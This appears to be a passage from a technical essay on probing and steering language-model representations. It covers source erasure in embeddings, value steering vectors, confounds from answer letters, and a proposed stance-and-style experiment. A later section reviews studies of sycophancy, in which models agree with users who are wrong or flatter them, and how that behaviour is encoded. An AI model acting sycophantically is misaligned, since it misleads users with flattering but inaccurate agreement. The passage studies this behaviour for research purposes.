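The model assumes that Z, C, U and E are uncorrelated. The covariance between X and C is then B₂Var(C), so erasing it removes only directions that carry the source. If content and source were correlated, the covariance would also include B₁Cov(Z, C), and the eraser would remove some content, as it removed some of the stance in the thousand essays.

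Fan and colleagues tested the method on congressional bills, executive orders and newspaper articles, which human coders had sorted into 21 policy areas such as education. They grouped the vectors into 21 clusters and measured purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common policy area in their cluster. With the small embedding model MiniLM, erasing source information from the vectors raised purity from 0.346 to 0.507 for bills and newspapers, and from 0.391 to 0.448 for bills and orders. Purity rose for all ten embedding models and every combination of sources, though sometimes by as little as 0.001.

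The method also helped match documents about the same event. With one multilingual model, the nearest document to a German or French summary of a Swiss court case was its correct translation 18% of the time before language information was removed and 75% of the time after. Across the datasets of matched documents, the improvement was larger when the direction of greatest variance accounted for more of the total variance, presumably because that direction often encoded the source or language. Erasers trained on the political or legal documents did not harm performance on unrelated retrieval tests.

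The researchers note that the projection may distort the remaining content and does not remove unrecorded properties. The method also needs source labels, and it did not help with news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a few articles each. It was less useful for court summaries that blend facts, judgements and framing. The same problem may arise with stance, since framing often conveys a position.

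These results concern topic. A bill to expand immigration and an article calling for less immigration belong to the same policy area, so purity improves when they are in the same cluster. The test cannot show whether the vectors still distinguish the two positions.

For some stance labels, erasing the source would also erase the stance. In Liu and colleagues' news collection, the outlet determines the political side. LEACE would give every outlet the same mean representation, so left-wing and right-wing articles would also have the same mean. No linear probe could then predict the label better than a constant, however clearly the original representations encoded it. Erasing the author from Tam's tweets would have the same effect, except for any member who changed party. An analyst who wants to remove the source but keep the stance needs sources that publish both sides.

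### The circle of human values

Values such as achievement and benevolence are broader than policy positions. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the steering vectors for 20 values have the same arrangement.

For each value, they used 200 questions, each with one answer that expresses the value and one neutral answer. They computed a steering vector for each value, subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each, and measured the cosine between every pair. If the values are evenly spaced around the circle, neighbours are 18 degrees apart and should have a cosine of 0.95, while opposites should have a cosine of −1. The table gives the rank correlation between these predictions and the cosines measured in Qwen3.5-9B,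 before and after training to follow instructions.

| Steering vector | Original model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified activations) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Mean difference between answers | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Difference in sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Optimised to change answers (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Optimised on preferences (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 |

The optimised vectors were about as good at making the model choose the intended answer, but they showed almost no sign of the circle. A vector can therefore change the answer without representing the value as the theory predicts. Vectors that fitted the circle better also had more predictable side effects. Steering towards one value tended to make the model choose answers that expressed compatible values and avoid those that expressed opposing ones.

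The reported p-value for the highest correlation is below 10⁻¹³, but this overstates the certainty. It seems to have been computed as if all 190 pairs of values were independent, but the pairs come from only 20 vectors, so an error in one vector affects 19 pairs. Shuffling the order of the values on the circle many times and recomputing the correlation each time would give a fairer test.

Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether wording mattered by paraphrasing every question and both answers, then computing new vectors. The contrast between the two kinds of method remained, so the original phrasing did not cause it. But paraphrasing keeps the topic, and compatible values may come up in similar discussions. Some examples also have several value labels, which could make neighbouring vectors alike. When the researchers favoured examples with a single label, the correlations fell but remained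 significant. Because of the neutral answers, a vector could also represent mentioning a value rather than endorsing it.

### From definitions of values to decisions

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe trained on abstract descriptions of a value also detects it in concrete situations. They covered ten values, including patriotism, equality and curiosity, in six models. They trained the probes on explanations of sentences about each value, in which GPT-4o had scored every word from 0 to 6 for relevance.

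The probes responded more to stories involving their own value than to stories about other values, even when the story did not name the value. For example, a curiosity probe should respond to a story about children who spend hours deciphering an old diary. The probes also responded to reasoning about decisions that involved their value. These results rule out probes that only detect the value's name or respond to all values alike.

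The probes may detect topic, because the relevant training sentences had to name the value while the irrelevant ones could be about anything else. For patriotism, one relevant sentence says that it unites diverse populations, and an irrelevant one describes children playing by a pond. A probe trained on such sentences may respond to any discussion of patriotism, including an attack on it. To test whether the probe detects endorsement, the researchers would need texts that support each value and texts that reject it.

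Steering along the probe directions changed how relevant the model judged a value to be in a story, and which of two actions it chose. It had no clear effect on judgements about the abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors. They also mention the simpler explanation that the model was already almost certain about the abstract cases. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds of an answer, a probability of 50% rises to 73%, but one of 99% rises only to 99.6%. The researchers had left out stories on which the model was nearly certain, so the comparison favoured a larger effect in the concrete cases.

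### Twenty-one vectors for one direction

Steering vectors for different values may be almost identical. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied 21 workplace values, such as integrity, innovation and confidentiality. They first compared responses that followed all the values relevant to a situation with responses that violated all of them. In three models, the average cosine between the resulting vectors was between 0.91 and 0.94.

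The cause is a correlation in the training pairs. If a situation involves both innovation and confidentiality, the same two responses help define both vectors, and each response either follows both values or violates both. The vectors therefore mostly represent compliance in general, much as some truth probes had learned to detect obedience.

To separate the values, Mittal and colleagues gave the model two prompts for each situation, one listing every relevant value and the other omitting one. They kept the pair only if a judge model classified the second response as no longer complying with the omitted value and both responses as still complying with at least half of the others. The average absolute cosine fell to 0.09 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.10 in Mistral-7B and 0.45 in Phi-3.5-mini.

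Low overlap does not guarantee that each vector represents its own value. Only 384 pairs passed the filter for Qwen, about 18 per value, and averages of so few noisy differences can be nearly perpendicular by chance. The researchers also tested the vectors' effects directly, dividing the average change in compliance with the intended value by the average size of the change in the other values. The ratio was −0.53 for Qwen, −0.14 for Mistral and 0.45 for Phi. Steering towards a value therefore reduced compliance with it on average in Qwen and Mistral, and in all three models the intended change was smaller than the average change in the other values.

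When the prompt listed the relevant values, adding the combined vector still raised the share of situations in which the model followed all of them, from 67.4% to 69.6% in Qwen, from 72.1% to 75.2% in Mistral and from 60.5% to 72.6% in Phi. The gains in Qwen and Mistral were not statistically significant. The vector could produce gains like these by making the model more compliant in general, without separating any values.

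### A judgement or a letter

Many steering experiments measure success with multiple-choice questions, so the answer format could explain their results. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with NormBank, a collection of situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. They built steering vectors from questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then changed which letter stood for which judgement and applied the same vectors.

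A vector built to favour "expected" should now favour whichever letter means "expected" if it represents that judgement, but should still favour C if it represents the letter. The table gives the increase in the target's log-probability relative to the alternative's, first for the original letters and then for the intended judgements. The figures are averages over four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

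| Meaning of A / B / C | Original letters | Intended judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The vectors mostly followed the letters, and under two of the new arrangements they moved the model away from the intended judgement. Testing only the original arrangement would have made the steering look like a clear success.

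Gao and colleagues then used gradients to find the directions that most affect the model's choice between answer letters. The part of each steering vector along these few directions had 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of the effect on the letters. The rest of the vector produced 1%. When they built the vectors from activations at the end of the situation, before the answer options appeared, the effect on the letters almost vanished.

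The problem is common but not universal. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether actions are bad, okay or good, the vectors followed the intended judgement under all five new arrangements. A fuller test on NormBank also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers. In that test, Qwen's vectors followed the judgement more than the letter, while the other three models' vectors followed the letter more.

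Multiple-choice scores can also disagree with what a model writes. Published steering vectors for refusal made two Llama 2 models choose the refusing option much more often but did not increase refusals in free text. Sycophancy vectors increased sycophancy in free text but not in multiple-choice answers. Tam's experiment avoids this problem because the model completes sentences freely. Abootorabi and colleagues measured behaviour with two-option questions, so the effects on answers need to be checked against free text. However, a preference for one letter would not by itself explain why 20 values form a circle.

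### Agreement and praise

Sycophancy in conversation can involve both stance and style, since a chatbot may adopt a user's position or merely flatter the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) used differences between class means to look for separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. On simple maths problems in Qwen3-30B, the directions separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. Praise was separable by layer 8.

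Praise may separate early because it shows in the wording, while separating genuine from sycophantic agreement may require the model to work out the answer first. Comparing two kinds of agreement helps to rule out agreeable wording as the explanation, but correctness could still explain the result. The user is right when the agreement is genuine and wrong when it is sycophantic, so a probe that only detects whether the user's sum is correct could separate the two. Cases where the model disagrees with a wrong answer would help to show whether the probe detects sycophancy or just the user's error.

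Sycophantic agreement may not have a single mechanism either. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a user's stated opinion enters the representation of the prompt's last token early and biases the answer the model retrieves. A small set of attention heads, which move information between tokens, carries the opinion. When the user only asks "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppresses the original answer. A direction found using prompts that state an opinion may therefore miss sycophancy that follows a challenge without one.

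### Crossing stance with style

None of these studies varies stance and style separately and then measures what a probe does when their usual combination is reversed. An experiment could do this as follows:

1. Choose several policy questions. For each one, collect formal and casual essays on both sides that discuss the same issues, such as cost and fairness.
2. Have raters check that each rewritten essay keeps its stance, and agree beforehand whether any loaded wording counts as part of the stance.
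3. Make most supporting essays in the training set formal and most opposing ones casual. Repeat with correlations from 0 to 1.
4. Fit an ordinary probe, a probe after LEACE, a probe after removing the style direction estimated within each stance, and a paraphrase-invariant probe.
5. Test them on equal numbers of all four combinations, with new authors and new policy questions, and report each combination separately.

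The errors would show what each probe had learned. In the earlier example with a noisy stance coordinate, the ordinary probe failed mostly on the rare combinations, and the probe after LEACE failed mostly on the common ones. A probe that measured stance alone did equally well on both.

The test set needs enough essays from the rare combinations, which are casual supporters and formal opponents. A random fifth of the thousand essays would contain about 20 of these, so an accuracy of 84% on them would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. A test set with 250 essays for each combination of stance and style would contain 500 of them, and the margin would be about 3 points. The margin would be wider if a few authors wrote many of the essays.

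A second version of the experiment could vary the language model's training. Researchers would train one copy of the model further on essays in which stance and style are correlated, and another on a balanced set. They would then fit probes to both copies using the same balanced essays. If the probe on the first copy still did worse on essays by casual supporters and formal opponents, the correlation would have affected how the model represents stance.
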